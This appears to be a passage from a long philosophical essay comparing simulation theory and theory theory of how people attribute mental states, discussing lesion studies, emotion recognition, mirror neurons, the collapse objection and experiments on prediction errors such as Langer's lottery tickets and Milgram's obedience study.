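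Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015), in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, looked for this default in preferences. They asked 24 Austrian students which of two colours they preferred for a product's packaging, and which a typical student of the same sex and a typical retiree of the opposite sex would prefer. The students' predictions matched their own choices more often for the other student than for the retiree. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a match were less than a fifth as high for the retiree. Predictions also took longer than choices, and took longest for the retiree. These results fit the idea that people start from their own preference and then adjust it. However, if people instead relied on a theory that students have similar tastes, their predictions for the other student would also match their own choices more often.

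Schurz and colleagues tried to separate simulation from theorising by sometimes offering two shades of one colour, such as two greens. They reasoned that people can hardly have a theory about a difference they can barely put into words, so these pairs should encourage simulation. But brain regions linked to thinking about oneself were no more active for two greens than for green and blue, and other regions showed a pattern that looked more like theorising. They concluded that people use both strategies at once.

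Patients with brain damage provide evidence that holding back one's own knowledge is a separate ability. In a task that Samson and colleagues devised, and which Saxe describes, a neighbour watches through a window as someone puts a passport in a pizza box. After the neighbour leaves, the person replaces the passport with scissors. The neighbour then returns and looks at the closed box, and the patient has to say what the neighbour thinks is inside. A patient called WBA, who had damage to the left frontal lobe, answered "scissors" or its equivalent on almost every trial. But when WBA did not know where an object really was, he could easily attribute a false belief about it. Another patient, PF, who had damage where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, mostly gave answers like "pizza", which matched the box's appearance.

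WBA's errors fit simulation theory well, but they also fit Leslie's theory, in which a control process has to suppress the belief that matches the facts. PF's errors are harder for simulation theory to explain. All the patients could say what was really in the box, so PF could still form beliefs about its contents and had lost some further ability needed to work out someone else's beliefs. Saxe infers that attribution depends on mechanisms other than those people use to form their own beliefs. A simulation theorist could answer that PF's reasoning was intact and that the damage affected only how PF set up the pretence or made the final judgement. That is possible, but it means the case provides no evidence for simulation.

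It is also unclear how people set aside what they know. Mazor (2026) studied people pretending not to know something. Their peers could not tell, but statistical analysis revealed traces of overacting in their decisions. Mazor suggests that the pretenders relied on a rich but simplified internal model of how they think. If attributors also use such a model when they pretend not to know about the almond milk, the first step of simulating Noor already depends on stored information about minds. But Mazor's participants had to act as if they were ignorant, which may take more deliberate planning than imagining Noor's point of view.

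### Losing an emotion

Some of the best-known evidence for simulation concerns how people recognize emotions in faces. Goldman thinks they do this by low-level simulation, which is automatic and usually unconscious, unlike the deliberate imagining in Noor's case. *Both of Us Disgusted in My Insula* describes his proposal that seeing an emotional face directly produces weak activity in the brain areas responsible for that emotion, without any pretend inputs.

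Bruno Wicker and colleagues tested this for disgust in 2003. Participants in a brain scanner watched videos of disgusted faces and later inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula, a region folded deep within the side of the brain, was especially active in both conditions. This suggests that feeling disgust and seeing it share a mechanism. But it does not show whether the activity helped participants recognise the disgust or came after they recognised it.

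If people recognise an emotion by simulating it, brain damage that impairs the emotion should also impair their ability to recognise it. Andrew Calder and colleagues reported in 2000 that damage to the insula reduced the experience of disgust and impaired recognition of disgusted faces. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found in 1994, and again in nine people in 1999, that patients with damage to the amygdala have trouble recognising fear in faces. Other researchers have found that such patients show fewer bodily signs of fear in the laboratory and take more risks in daily life. Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected these paired deficits in 2005 and argued that simulation best explains them. A theory theorist would have to explain why damage that impairs an emotion should also impair knowledge of its facial expression.

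Saxe replies that the patients have lost much less than simulation theory implies. People with amygdala damage can still recognise fear from posture, whether the body is still or moving, and from the social context. They know what kinds of situation frighten people, and they can make a normal fearful face on request. The best-known of them, SM, tended not to look at the eyes, and when researchers told her to look there, her difficulty in recognising fearful faces disappeared. Her amygdala was as damaged as before, so she seems to have been missing information from the face rather than an emotion to simulate. This finding undermines the argument from fear more than the others do, because it explains her original errors without appealing to simulation.

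The case for simulation is stronger for disgust. Huntington's disease damages the mechanism for disgust, among other things, and people who have it have trouble feeling disgust and recognising it in faces. They can still perceive faces and know about disgust, so neither poor vision nor missing knowledge explains the difficulty. But they recognise disgust normally from other visual evidence. Barlassina concludes in *Simulation is not enough* that people use simulation to recognise disgust in faces, and also need a theory to recognise it from other visual evidence.

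Healthy people show a milder version of the pairing. *Associations between Feeling and Judging the Emotions of Happiness and Fear*, a large field study, found that people who had only very weak experiences of fear or happiness were worse at recognising that emotion in faces. The researchers point out that people might simulate the emotion each time they recognise it, or that feeling it might have helped them learn the expression while growing up. The second explanation is compatible with theory theory. People who felt more fear were also better at recognising happiness and surprise, which simulating fear would not explain.

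### Mirror neurons

At the end of the 1980s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his team in Parma were recording from single cells in an area of the macaque brain that controls actions such as grasping. They later noticed by chance that some of these cells also fired when the monkey watched an experimenter grasp something. Researchers named them mirror neurons, and later studies found signs of a similar mechanism in people. In 1998, Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese proposed that mirror neurons might contribute to mindreading. *A Unifying View of the Basis of Social Cognition* (Gallese, Keysers and Rizzolatti, 2004) went further and argued that the brain links one's own actions and feelings directly to those of others. It called this mechanism "simulation".

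Two experiments seemed to show that mirror neurons respond to what someone intends. In one, a monkey watched an experimenter pick up food either to eat it or to put it in a container, and some of the cells fired differently for the two actions before the movements looked different. In the other, the monkey watched a hand reach behind a screen. The cells fired if the monkey had seen an object there, but not if the experimenter was only miming a grasp.

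Saxe points out that the actions in each pair also differed physically. The food ended up in different places, and the hand behind the screen either closed on an object or did not. The cells might therefore be predicting movements without representing intentions. To separate the two, she proposed what is in effect a false-belief task for mirror neurons. The actor sees an apple on a table, and then something blocks her view. The monkey sees someone remove the apple, but the actor doesn't, and she reaches for it. She intends to grasp an apple, but her movement is a reach towards an empty table, like the mime. Saxe predicted that the mirror neurons would not respond.

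Other critics think mirroring may come after understanding. Pierre Jacob suggests that the observer first works out what someone intends, and that the mirror mechanism then predicts the next movement. To rule this out, researchers would have to disrupt the mechanism and see whether understanding suffers. According to the 2017 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody had done this with monkeys, and the evidence from people with brain damage was inconclusive at best.

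In *Mirroring, Mindreading, and Simulation*, Goldman accepts that mirroring is not itself mindreading, but argues that some mindreading is based on it. Even if he is right, mirroring could not explain how anyone works out what Noor believes, because no expression or movement is typical of someone who thinks a pitcher contains oat milk.

### The fifty pictures

Most of this evidence concerns the brain, but *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017) compared the accuracy of two ways of judging what someone feels. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Understand Others’ Minds, ‘Being’ Them Beats Reading Them*, 12 people looked at 50 pictures, ranging from very unpleasant to pleasant, and rated how each made them feel while a webcam recorded their faces. Another 73 people then tried to predict the ratings. Some saw the pictures, some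 saw the recordings, and some saw both.

Participants who saw the pictures were much more accurate than those who saw only the faces. Chicago Booth Review's *Understanding Other People Requires ‘Being’ Them, Not Reading Them* (2017) reports that they did better 92 per cent of the time in one experiment. Seeing the face as well as the picture did not help. The pictures were still the better guide when the people being filmed had tried to make their expressions easy to read, and even when participants judged their own reactions from a month earlier. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose between picture and face on every trial, they chose the picture only about 48 per cent of the time.

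Zhou, Majka and Epley describe viewing the picture as simulation and reading the face as theorisation. The results support an assumption simulation theorists need, that people react to the same things in similar ways, so one's own reaction is a good guide to a stranger's. But the researchers varied what evidence people had and did not control how people used it. Someone who sees a picture of a wound can consult her own reaction or apply the generalisation that people dislike the sight of wounds. Theory theorists have never held that attributors should look only at faces. A better test would be whether people with unusual reactions to the pictures made correspondingly unusual predictions.

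The participants who saw the pictures also didn't need to pretend, because they were looking at what had caused the stranger's feelings, whereas anyone simulating Noor has to imagine her situation. In *Perspective mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) asked people to imagine another person's perspective before doing various tasks, such as reading emotions from faces and postures, spotting lies and predicting what a spouse would like to do. This reduced egocentric bias but did not make them more accurate, and if anything made them slightly worse. Talking to the other person did improve accuracy. A simulation theorist can accept this result, since the theory is about how people attribute mental states and doesn't imply that they do so accurately. People who set aside their own preferences still have to replace them with something, and a husband who doesn't know what his wife would like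 to do can only guess.

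## Are the two accounts really different?

Simulation theorists accept that the attributor uses some information, such as what to leave out of the pretence. Some philosophers think that simulation theory is then no longer a rival to theory theory, because simulating Noor would be one way of using a theory about minds. They call this the threat of collapse.

### Pretending to be a bridge

According to Robins in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, Daniel Dennett raised the worry in 1987. To find out how a suspension bridge will behave in a high wind by pretending to be one, I would need to know a lot about suspension bridges. Dennett thought the same must be true of pretending to have someone's beliefs.

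1. Someone can predict what a thing will do by pretending to be it only if she knows how things of that kind behave.
2. An attributor who simulates Noor predicts what Noor will think and do by pretending to have her beliefs and desires.
3. So the attributor must know how people with such beliefs and desires think and act.
4. Knowledge of that sort is what theory theorists mean by a theory of minds.
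5. So simulating Noor is a way of applying a theory.

Goldman rejects the first premise because the attributor, like Noor, has a decision-making process she can experiment on. The premise is true of bridges, since nobody has a bridge inside her. Goldman calls a simulation theory-driven if the simulator needs a theory to work out what happens next, and process-driven if a process like the target's produces the next state. Heal replied in much the same way in a 1996 paper, which Stich and Nichols (1997) discuss in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*. Heal's example was a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, which doesn't have to contain a description of how aircraft behave.

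Frank Jackson and others answered that the simulator must still assume that her target is like her. Martin Davies and Tony Stone call this assumption the Me-You Principle: if I would be in a certain mental state in some circumstances, then, other things being equal, so would someone else. This is a generalisation about mental states, and so a small piece of psychological theory. Robins reports that Goldman, Heal and several other simulation theorists accept the principle as a background assumption.

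They may have conceded more than they had to. A spring balance weighs flour correctly only because gravity is about equally strong in every kitchen, yet nothing in the balance represents gravity. Similarly, the attributor's success can depend on Noor's mind resembling her own, even if the attributor never represents that resemblance. This answer works best for someone who simulates everybody in the same way. Someone who simulates a colleague readily, makes adjustments for a retiree and doesn't try to simulate a wasp must have some information about who resembles her and how. But the Me-You Principle is still a very thin theory. Nobody could work out from it what Noor believes about the milk, because that answer has to come from the attributor's own reasoning.

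### The heart on the stairs

A second version of the argument is harder to answer because it starts from the premise that the attributor uses her own mind and still leads to the conclusion that she has a tacit theory. Heal illustrates it by imagining a woman who can unhook her heart, feed it pretend inputs and observe the result without being aware of doing so. Someone asks her what happens to a man's heart when he climbs three flights of stairs. She feels a slight flutter, and "120 beats a minute" comes to mind.

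The size of the woman's heart affects one group of her answers, and the strength of its muscle affects another. If an illness weakened the muscle, the second group would change together and the rest would stay the same. On Davies's account of tacit knowledge, this pattern shows that someone knows a principle. The woman therefore counts as tacitly knowing a theory of hearts because she can consult her own heart. By the same reasoning, anyone who can consult her own mind tacitly knows a theory of minds.

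Heal notices that this theory must be true if people's hearts are alike, and that the person who has it cannot forget part of it, both of which are odd features for a theory. She thinks they make it a superior kind of tacit knowledge. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that it isn't knowledge, since a heart is the subject of a theory of hearts rather than a theory itself.

Davies tries to stop the collapse by looking at what the simulator thinks about. If she imagines "I believe that the milk is oat", she is thinking about mental states, and the process connecting her thoughts may well embody a psychological theory, but if she imagines only that the milk is oat, she is thinking about milk. Suppose Noor believes that the spare carton is either in the fridge or on the shelf, and that it isn't on the shelf. The simulator supposes both things, concludes that the carton is in the fridge,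 and attributes this conclusion to Noor. She reaches the conclusion by using a rule of logic, which is different from knowing that people tend to reason by that rule.

Heal doubts that this is enough, because the attributor starts with one thought about what Noor believes and ends with another, and the pattern linking the two justifies talk of a tacit theory. Robins adds that Davies's reply leaves out desires. Vincent wants to predict whether Yvonne will go to the zoo, and he knows that she will go if it is sunny. He should expect her to go if she believes that it is sunny, but not if she merely wants it to be. He has to keep track of which of his pretend states are beliefs and which are desires, so Robins concludes that he is using information about minds after all. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) argues that the risk of collapse is small when someone simulates reasoning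 about what is true, but very great when she simulates a decision, if decisions always need a desire as well as a belief, as Humeans think.

Vincent does have to keep beliefs and desires apart, but he also has to do that when he plans his own weekend. His planning system responds differently to wanting sunshine and to believing that the sun is out, and it can do this without classifying either as a mental state. If that were enough for a tacit theory of minds, every animal that acts on its beliefs and desires would have one, even if it couldn't attribute a belief to anybody. The word "theory" would then no longer refer to what theory theorists wanted to use to explain attribution.

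Robins accepts that, even if the argument succeeds, Goldman may have correctly described how people attribute mental states. Goldman's account would then be the right version of theory theory. So the collapse would change how philosophers classify the process, but they would still have to find out which process people use.

Heal avoids the collapse by asking instead how the ability to think about someone's thoughts relates to the ability to think about what those thoughts are about. She thinks the first is an extension of the second, much as wondering what would happen if it rained extends the ability to judge that it is raining. So knowing about bank rates helps us think about other people's thoughts about bank rates, though it does not help us deal with babies. Theory theorists treat the two abilities as separate and assume that such knowledge need not help. The argument about hearts therefore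 cannot turn Heal's view into theory theory, but her view leaves the inner mechanism open.

### Two ways to run a simulation

The two accounts are hard to tell apart partly because "simulation", in its ordinary sense, can involve a theory. To predict when a forest fire in Yellowstone will reach the nearest towns, a programmer might write equations for the effects of wind, moisture and tree density, and run them on a computer. Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, call this information-based simulation, because the model consists of stored information about fires. Off-line simulation detaches a mechanism from its usual job and uses it for another, without consulting information about the thing to be predicted. They compare this to how the black heron uses its wings to shade the water when it fishes, as well as to fly.

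Either theory can explain the following example. Sven believes that all Italians like pasta. He meets Maria, and someone tells him she is Italian. The task is to predict what he will say if asked whether Maria likes pasta.

An attributor who simulates Sven off-line feeds her own inference mechanism the pretend beliefs that all Italians like pasta and that Maria is Italian. The mechanism produces the conclusion that Maria likes pasta. The attributor then believes that Sven will infer this, but she does not come to believe it herself, since she may know that Maria hates pasta. She has predicted Sven's inference without using the information that people apply their generalisations to new cases.

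She could also enter Sven's two beliefs into a stored model of how people reason and run it forward, as the programmer does with the wind and the trees. Her prediction would then come from the model's information about reasoning, even if the process felt just like putting herself in Sven's place. If that information were wrong or incomplete, her prediction could be wrong too, however well she reasoned herself. A theory theorist can accept all of this, because a stored model of how people reason is a theory in the broad sense that Stich and Nichols use. Only the off-line version competes with theory theory, because it alone replaces information about inference with the attributor's own inference.

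The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Goldman supported his account by citing Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had proposed that people often answer questions about the world by doing something like running a model. Nichols and colleagues object that this is information-based simulation, which almost nobody denies people can do. The controversial kind is off-line simulation. A language model playing a character also produces something that looks like a simulation, but that appearance alone doesn't show which kind it is.

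Stich and Nichols also distinguish another procedure that people call simulation, in which the attributor doesn't pretend at all. If I want to know what total you will get for 123 + 456 + 789, I can add the numbers myself, get 1,368, and predict that you will too. I have put myself in your actual situation, as the participants who saw the fifty pictures did. People obviously can do this, but that is no evidence that their decision-making works on pretend beliefs and desires.

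### Dividing the work

Most leading authors on both sides now accept some mixture of the two accounts. In their 2003 book *Mindreading*, Nichols and Stich hold that people predict other people's inferences with their own inference mechanism, but rely on stored information to work out what others want or see. In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Goldman holds that people mainly simulate but also use theory, for example to choose the pretend inputs. Josef Perner and Anton Kühberger suggested in 2005 that people simulate when they have no suitable theory.

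Stich and Nichols describe a mixture of simulation and theory in which the attributor simulates how someone's beliefs will change and then applies a tacit theory to predict the decision. If the customer tells Noor that the coffee tastes of nuts, the attributor might work out the conclusion about almond milk herself, then use something like the practical syllogism to predict that Noor will make another cup. In another mixture, the attributor relies mainly on a theory of reasoning but fills the gaps with her own beliefs. In 1997, Nichols would have predicted that if Bill Clinton died, Stich would think Al Gore had become president. He had never discussed the matter with Stich and would have assumed that Stich also knew who the vice-president was. Stich and Nichols doubt that it is useful to ask which side wins in cases like these. They think the word "simulation" covers so many processes that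 researchers should ask which process people use for which prediction.

Heal assigns to simulation only the transitions between states with content that are rational or at least intelligible. Noor's belief that the pitcher contains almond milk and her desire to get the order right make sense of her going back to the fridge, so an attributor can think her way from them to the action. Suppose instead that Noor has taken a pill that will make her irritable. The pill is not a state with content, and it gives her no reason to be cross. An attributor who imagines swallowing it will not become irritable, and she cannot reason her way to the result. She has to know what the pill does or take one herself, which Stich and Nichols mention as another case of putting oneself in the actual situation.

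Heal can put the pill outside the limit before anyone has tried to predict its effect, but other cases are less clear. Kahneman and Tversky described two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr Tees that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Ninety-six per cent of people said that Mr Tees would be more upset. Stich and Nichols suspect that this is correct, but they can't see why it would be strictly rational for him to be more upset, since both men have missed their flights and neither could have done anything about it. Heal uses "rational" more loosely, so that a reaction counts as rational if one can see some point in it. Stich and Nichols complain that this lets her call a reaction rational whenever people predict it correctly and irrational whenever they don't, so that no error could count against her.

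The complaint is fair unless Heal can say in advance which reactions are intelligible. Stich and Nichols suggest keeping the limit but dropping the appeal to rationality. Research would then have to establish which mental mechanisms accept pretend inputs and which respond only to real ones. This version is easier to test, but it gives up Heal's explanation of why the limit falls where it does.

### Doing without both

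Defenders of the embodied view, such as Shaun Gallagher, reject an assumption both theories share, that understanding other people has to involve attributing mental states to them. Gordon has moved towards this position in later work. Robins also mentions a rationality view, associated with Dennett and Heal, on which people predict what someone will do by working out what she ought to do given her beliefs and desires. Robins thinks people could do this either by theory or by simulation, so this view may not be a third competitor.

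Lavelle argues for pluralism, which starts from the different goals people have when they deal with one another. A parent who has learned that a certain toy quiets the baby can stop the crying without any idea of what the baby wants. At other times the parent does try to work out what the baby wants, and then it makes sense to ask how they do it. Pluralism therefore leaves either theory with fewer cases to explain, but it does not provide a third account of how someone works out that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

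For any given kind of attribution, one can still ask whether it comes from the process that would put the attributor in that state herself or from stored information about such states. The answer may differ between beliefs and decisions, or between disgust in a face and disgust in a posture. It also doesn't depend on whether one counts a working mind as a tacit theory, because the question is what would happen if the process or the information were damaged. Stich and Nichols suggest looking for people whose own decisions have become bizarre or who can hardly reach any. If their predictions of other people's decisions were correspondingly bad, that would be impressive evidence for simulation. But someone who could no longer decide whether to walk to the fridge, and still predicted Noor's trips as well as ever, would probably be relying on stored information about how people decide.

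## What do people's wrong predictions show about how they read minds?

Before Stich and Nichols proposed studying people with damaged decision-making, they looked for evidence in the mistakes of healthy people. A correct prediction rarely reveals how the attributor reached it, but a wrong one can reveal more, because a simulator can go wrong in fewer ways than someone who uses a theory. According to Nichols and colleagues, a simulator goes wrong only if her decision-making works differently from the target's or she started from the wrong pretend beliefs and desires. Someone who uses a theory can also go wrong because the theory contains a false principle or lacks a true one.

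Psychologists have found many situations in which something trivial affects people's decisions, though hardly anyone expects it to. Stich and Nichols used such cases to argue against simulation theory, and later writers call this the argument from error.

1. Some quirk of human psychology affects what people decide in a certain situation.
2. The predictor has the same quirk.
3. She also has an accurate idea of the target's situation, beliefs and desires.
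4. If she simulated the target, the quirk would affect her pretend decision too, and her prediction would be right.
5. Her prediction is wrong.
6. So she did not simulate the target.

To conclude that she used a theory, we must also assume that simulation and theory are the only possibilities. Stich and Nichols thought they were, provided that "theory" covers any stored information about minds.

### What the predictor doesn't know

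A model aeroplane in a wind tunnel will wobble at the same speed as the real one, even if the engineer's textbook doesn't mention the wobble. With a simulation, as Stich and Nichols put it, "what you don't know won't hurt you", whereas a prediction made from a theory can be wrong because the theory leaves something out.

Stich and Nichols express this difference by asking whether a capacity is cognitively penetrable, which means that its results depend on what the person knows or doesn't know about the subject. Predictions from a theory of minds are cognitively penetrable, since a gap in the theory leads to mistakes. Stich and Nichols took the term from Zenon Pylyshyn but use it differently. Pylyshyn calls a capacity impenetrable if beliefs and desires outside its own store of information cannot influence it. An innate folk psychology sealed off from the rest of the mind would be impenetrable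 in his sense but penetrable in theirs, because its predictions would still depend on the information inside it.

At first Stich and Nichols held that off-line simulation is not cognitively penetrable. Heal agreed that ignorance of psychology cannot spoil a properly set up simulation, but pointed out that false beliefs can. Suppose an attributor simulates a woman who is considering a job and correctly concludes that she will refuse it. The attributor may still discard this result because she believes the woman's close friend expects the woman to accept. A false belief can also lead to the wrong pretend inputs, for example if the attributor thinks all devout Catholics expect to go to hell for working in a hospital that performs abortions. And someone who is furious because she wrongly believes a colleague erased her files may be bad at simulating a calm person's decision.

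Stich and Nichols accepted all this and withdrew their claim. But neither they nor Heal thought such beliefs explained the mistakes people had made in experiments, and nobody had suggested which beliefs could be responsible.

### The lottery tickets

Both sides argued most about an experiment that Ellen Langer published in 1975. A few days before the Super Bowl, she sold $1 tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. Some buyers chose their ticket, while others took the one she offered. On the day before the game, she asked each buyer how much they would sell it for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who hadn't.

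Stich and Nichols described the experiment to undergraduates, who predicted no significant difference between the conditions. Paul Harris and Goldman objected that the students probably had the wrong pretend inputs. Each of Langer's buyers had experienced only one condition and had owned the ticket for several days before naming a price, whereas the students heard about both conditions and had a minute or two to answer. Stich and Nichols conceded that the objection was fair.

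With Alan Leslie and David Klein, they then ran a version designed to meet the objection. They first checked whether the delay mattered. Thirty people came in one at a time to judge whether 15 sentences were grammatical, and each received a ticket in a $30 lottery as a reward. The experimenter handed half of them a ticket and let the others pick one of three. About five minutes later, when they had judged the sentences, he said he might need to buy some tickets back and asked them to write down a price. Those who had picked their ticket again asked for much more, so the effect did not depend on a long delay.

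The researchers then made two videotapes of the procedure, with a confederate playing the participant. The tapes differed only in the first two minutes, when he either picked his ticket or received it. Each observer saw only one tape, with 38 watching him pick a ticket and 39 watching him receive one. The observers predicted both his answers about the sentences and his price.

| Average price | Ticket handed over | Ticket chosen |
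|---|---|---|
| Langer's buyers asked for | $1.96 | $8.67 |
| The 30 new participants asked for | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Observers predicted | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| Observers predicted, leaving out prices above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Neither difference between the two groups of observers was statistically significant. The observers were paying attention, since they predicted 84 per cent of the grammar judgements correctly, and all those interviewed remembered whether the man had had a choice. Nichols and colleagues argued that simulation theory therefore could not explain the observers' mistake. The observers came from the same population as the participants, so their decision-making should have worked in the same way, and they had watched everything that happened to the man. Their mistake was easy to understand if they were using a theory that contained nothing about the effect of choosing.

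The figures support this less firmly than the argument requires. Once the researchers left out the very high predictions, the observers did expect a higher price from the man who had chosen, by $1.15, about a quarter of the $4.69 difference between the two groups of actual participants. A difference that isn't significant may still be real, especially when a few very high answers can more than double an average. The argument depends on the observers having expected a smaller difference than the participants produced, and Nichols and colleagues did not report a test of that.

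### Does the effect exist?

A more serious problem is that other researchers could not produce the effect. Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues tried four times under the conditions that Nichols and colleagues had used. *Choice or No Choice* (1995), which appeared before the chapter it criticised, reports that people who chose their ticket did not ask for more. Kühberger and his colleagues concluded that the effect depends on an unknown combination of factors, and that researchers can hardly use the effect to judge how accurately people simulate until they understand that combination.

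Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, suggested that the difference might be cultural, since the new participants were presumably Austrian and the earlier ones American. They also mentioned an experiment in which a marble drawn from a coffee can determined which of two prizes each person got. People who drew the marble themselves, without looking, felt more able to influence its colour than those for whom the experimenter drew it. Still, they argued that their evidence didn't depend on the effect being easy to produce, because whatever had made their own participants ask for more was on the tape, and a simulator should have responded to it as those participants did.

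This last argument works only if there was a real difference for the observers to predict. With 15 people in each group and such variable prices, the original difference may have arisen by chance, and four failures to replicate it make that more likely. If so, the observers who predicted no difference were right.

Kühberger and colleagues also suggested that watching the man might have led observers to rely on his behaviour instead of simulating him. Nichols and colleagues had a better answer to this. People can usually see the person whose behaviour they are predicting, so if seeing them prevents simulation, most everyday mindreading must work some other way.

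Another of Stich and Nichols's original examples has become weaker. They had cited shoppers' preference for the right-hand item in a row of identical garments, which few people expect. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found that this preference appears only in one spatial arrangement, and that people can predict it correctly when they have enough information to imagine the situation properly. Simulation theorists had already argued that the predictions failed because people lacked this information.

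The best remaining example involves the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to want more for something they own than they would give up to get it. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed students a mug with their university's logo and asked about half of them to imagine owning it and say how much money they would trade it for. Then every student got a mug and could actually trade it for cash. In one group, students who had made a prediction expected to want $3.73 on average but wanted $5.40 once they had the mug. Those who had not made a prediction wanted $6.46, so predicting a low price may have lowered the price students later asked for.

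These students were predicting their own behaviour a few minutes ahead, so the predictor and the target had the same decision-making process. They had also examined the mug. Nichols and colleagues ask how simulation ever succeeds if people can't imagine owning a mug that is in front of them.

A simulation theorist can answer that the mechanism that makes owners reluctant to trade may respond only to real inputs, not to pretend ones. Stich and Nichols admit that a simulation theory restricted in this way explains failed predictions as well as theory theory does. Neither account specifies in advance which mistakes people will make, and each can explain any mistake afterwards. So the mug study counts against the view that people can simulate every process that affects their decisions, but not against the view that they can simulate some.

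### Which way the mistake goes

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, strengthened the argument by asking why people make one particular mistake and not another. She compares mindreading with predicting where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral waterslide. Many people wrongly expect the tube to keep curving. Someone who tested a small model of the slide might also misjudge the landing point, but their errors would fall on both sides of the true one. Errors that all go the same way suggest that people are relying on a false theory of motion.

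The comparison isn't quite fair, because a badly built model can also be wrong in the same direction every time. If its surface is too rough, for instance, the tube will always land short. Simulation theory does predict egocentric errors, which go in one direction. One example is the curse of knowledge, where adults and children tend to attribute their own knowledge to people who lack it. Saxe agrees that simulation theory easily explains this.

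Ted Ruffman's bead experiment, which Saxe describes, produced a different mistake. A child and an adult sit in front of two dishes. The round dish holds red and green beads, and the square one holds only yellow beads. Both watch the experimenter move a hidden bead from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. The experimenter then asks the child what colour the adult thinks it is. A good answer would be that the adult doesn't know, or thinks it is red or green. Most four-year-olds say that the adult thinks it is red.

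None of the children said yellow, so they were not guessing at random. If they had failed to set aside their own knowledge, they would have said green. If they had imagined not knowing, they should have had no reason to prefer red. Saxe thinks they applied the false generalisation that someone who is ignorant of a fact will be wrong about it.

In an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and colleagues reported in 1988, children also failed to credit another child with knowledge they would have had in her place. Two children saw that a container held only one kind of sweet. The experimenter then moved a sweet into a bag out of one child's sight and told that child what he had done. Four-year-olds who were told about the move worked out what was in the bag. But when the other child had only been told about it, most of them said that she did not know what was in the bag. Stich and Nichols point out that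 a child who simulated her would have reached the right answer. These children seem to have learned that people know what they have seen, but not yet that people also know what they can infer.

Saxe next argues from the order in which children come to understand mental states. Two-year-olds can reason correctly about someone whose desires differ from their own, but they take at least another year to do the same with beliefs. Children have had both beliefs and desires all along, so Saxe argues that the delay must come from their concepts. This is less persuasive than the argument from the beads, because pretend beliefs may be harder to keep up than pretend desires. A child who imagines believing that the toy is still in its original place has to hold back what she takes to be a fact, while one who imagines wanting broccoli only has to hold back her own taste.

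Adults often overestimate how reasonable other people are, but Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich found a case in which they underestimate it. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouse to claim more responsibility for the good events and less for the bad ones. Students who didn't know the couples expected an even stronger bias. Anyone who had used their own mind as a model for their spouse's should have predicted that their spouse would be as even-handed as they had just been.

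### Replies to Saxe

Goldman and Natalie Sebanz replied in 2005 with a different argument from error, and Jason Mitchell argued that the choice between the two theories was a false one. Short and Riggs gave the fullest defence in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (2016). They propose that people who simulate someone often leave out that person's biases, because the simulators are not in the situation that triggers those biases.

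Short and Riggs's clearest example is Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. An experimenter told 40 participants to give a student increasingly severe electric shocks for each mistake. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know this, and 26 of them continued to the highest level. Milgram had described the set-up to 14 psychology students at Yale, who thought that at most 3 per cent of people would go that far. Short and Riggs argue that the Yale students were thinking calmly, while the participants had a man in authority standing over them. Many of the participants were extremely tense, and three had uncontrollable seizures. Even hidden observers were astonished, but they were under no pressure either.

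This seems a good explanation of why people underestimate obedience, and it fits a version of simulation theory in which pretend inputs lack some of the effects of real ones. It is much less convincing for lottery tickets and mugs, because hardly anyone gets emotional about them. In those cases, Short and Riggs suggest, the target may decide quickly and intuitively while the predictor reasons slowly. Researchers could test this by making people predict under time pressure, which should improve their accuracy if Short and Riggs are right.

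Short and Riggs also discuss the third of Stich and Nichols's original examples, in which people were told that they were unusually good or bad at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones. They went on believing this even after learning that the test was bogus, which most people don't expect. Short and Riggs point out that observers who watched the whole session through a one-way mirror showed the same bias, and conclude that predictors would share it if their situation were similar enough. But the observers weren't predicting what anyone would believe. They had seen evidence that a participant was good at the task and went on believing it themselves after it was discredited. This doesn't show that they could have predicted the same bias in someone else.

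Short and Riggs explain the married couples' case with an idea that Kruger and Gilovich had considered, that people remember their own actions better than other people's and so claim too much responsibility for both good and bad events. In their view, predictors failed to simulate this effect of memory. That may explain why they didn't predict the real pattern, but not why they predicted selfishness instead. When Kruger and Gilovich asked the students for their reasons, 83 per cent said in effect, for at least one of the events, that people answer in ways that make them look good. As Carruthers noted, people can invent such explanations afterwards. Still, most of the students mentioned a generalisation that would produce exactly the mistake they made, so it is reasonable to suspect that they used it.

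Short and Riggs have a more ingenious answer to Ruffman, whose experiment they describe with a doll and sweets instead of an adult and beads. They propose that the child simulates the doll by first identifying what it doesn't know, that the sweet is green, and then telling herself to ignore this fact. That leaves two possible colours, red and green. But the instruction also stops her from answering "green", so she says "red". As children gain more control over their thinking, they learn to ignore the fact without suppressing the word.

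This explains the direction of the mistake without assuming that children hold a false generalisation about ignorance. It also implies that children who are better at holding back a response in games unrelated to minds should make the mistake less often. If Saxe is right, the children who stop making it should be those who have learned more about knowledge and ignorance. But even if Short and Riggs are right, the child has to work out what the doll doesn't know before she can ignore it, and she may do that by applying a principle about seeing and knowing.

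They also warn against assuming that people used a rule just because a rule can describe what they did. Someone who always feels disappointed when she imagines a journal rejecting her paper doesn't need a principle connecting rejection with disappointment. The warning is fair, but theory theorists can likewise reply that a prediction that matches the attributor's own reaction need not have come from that reaction.

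### When people get it right

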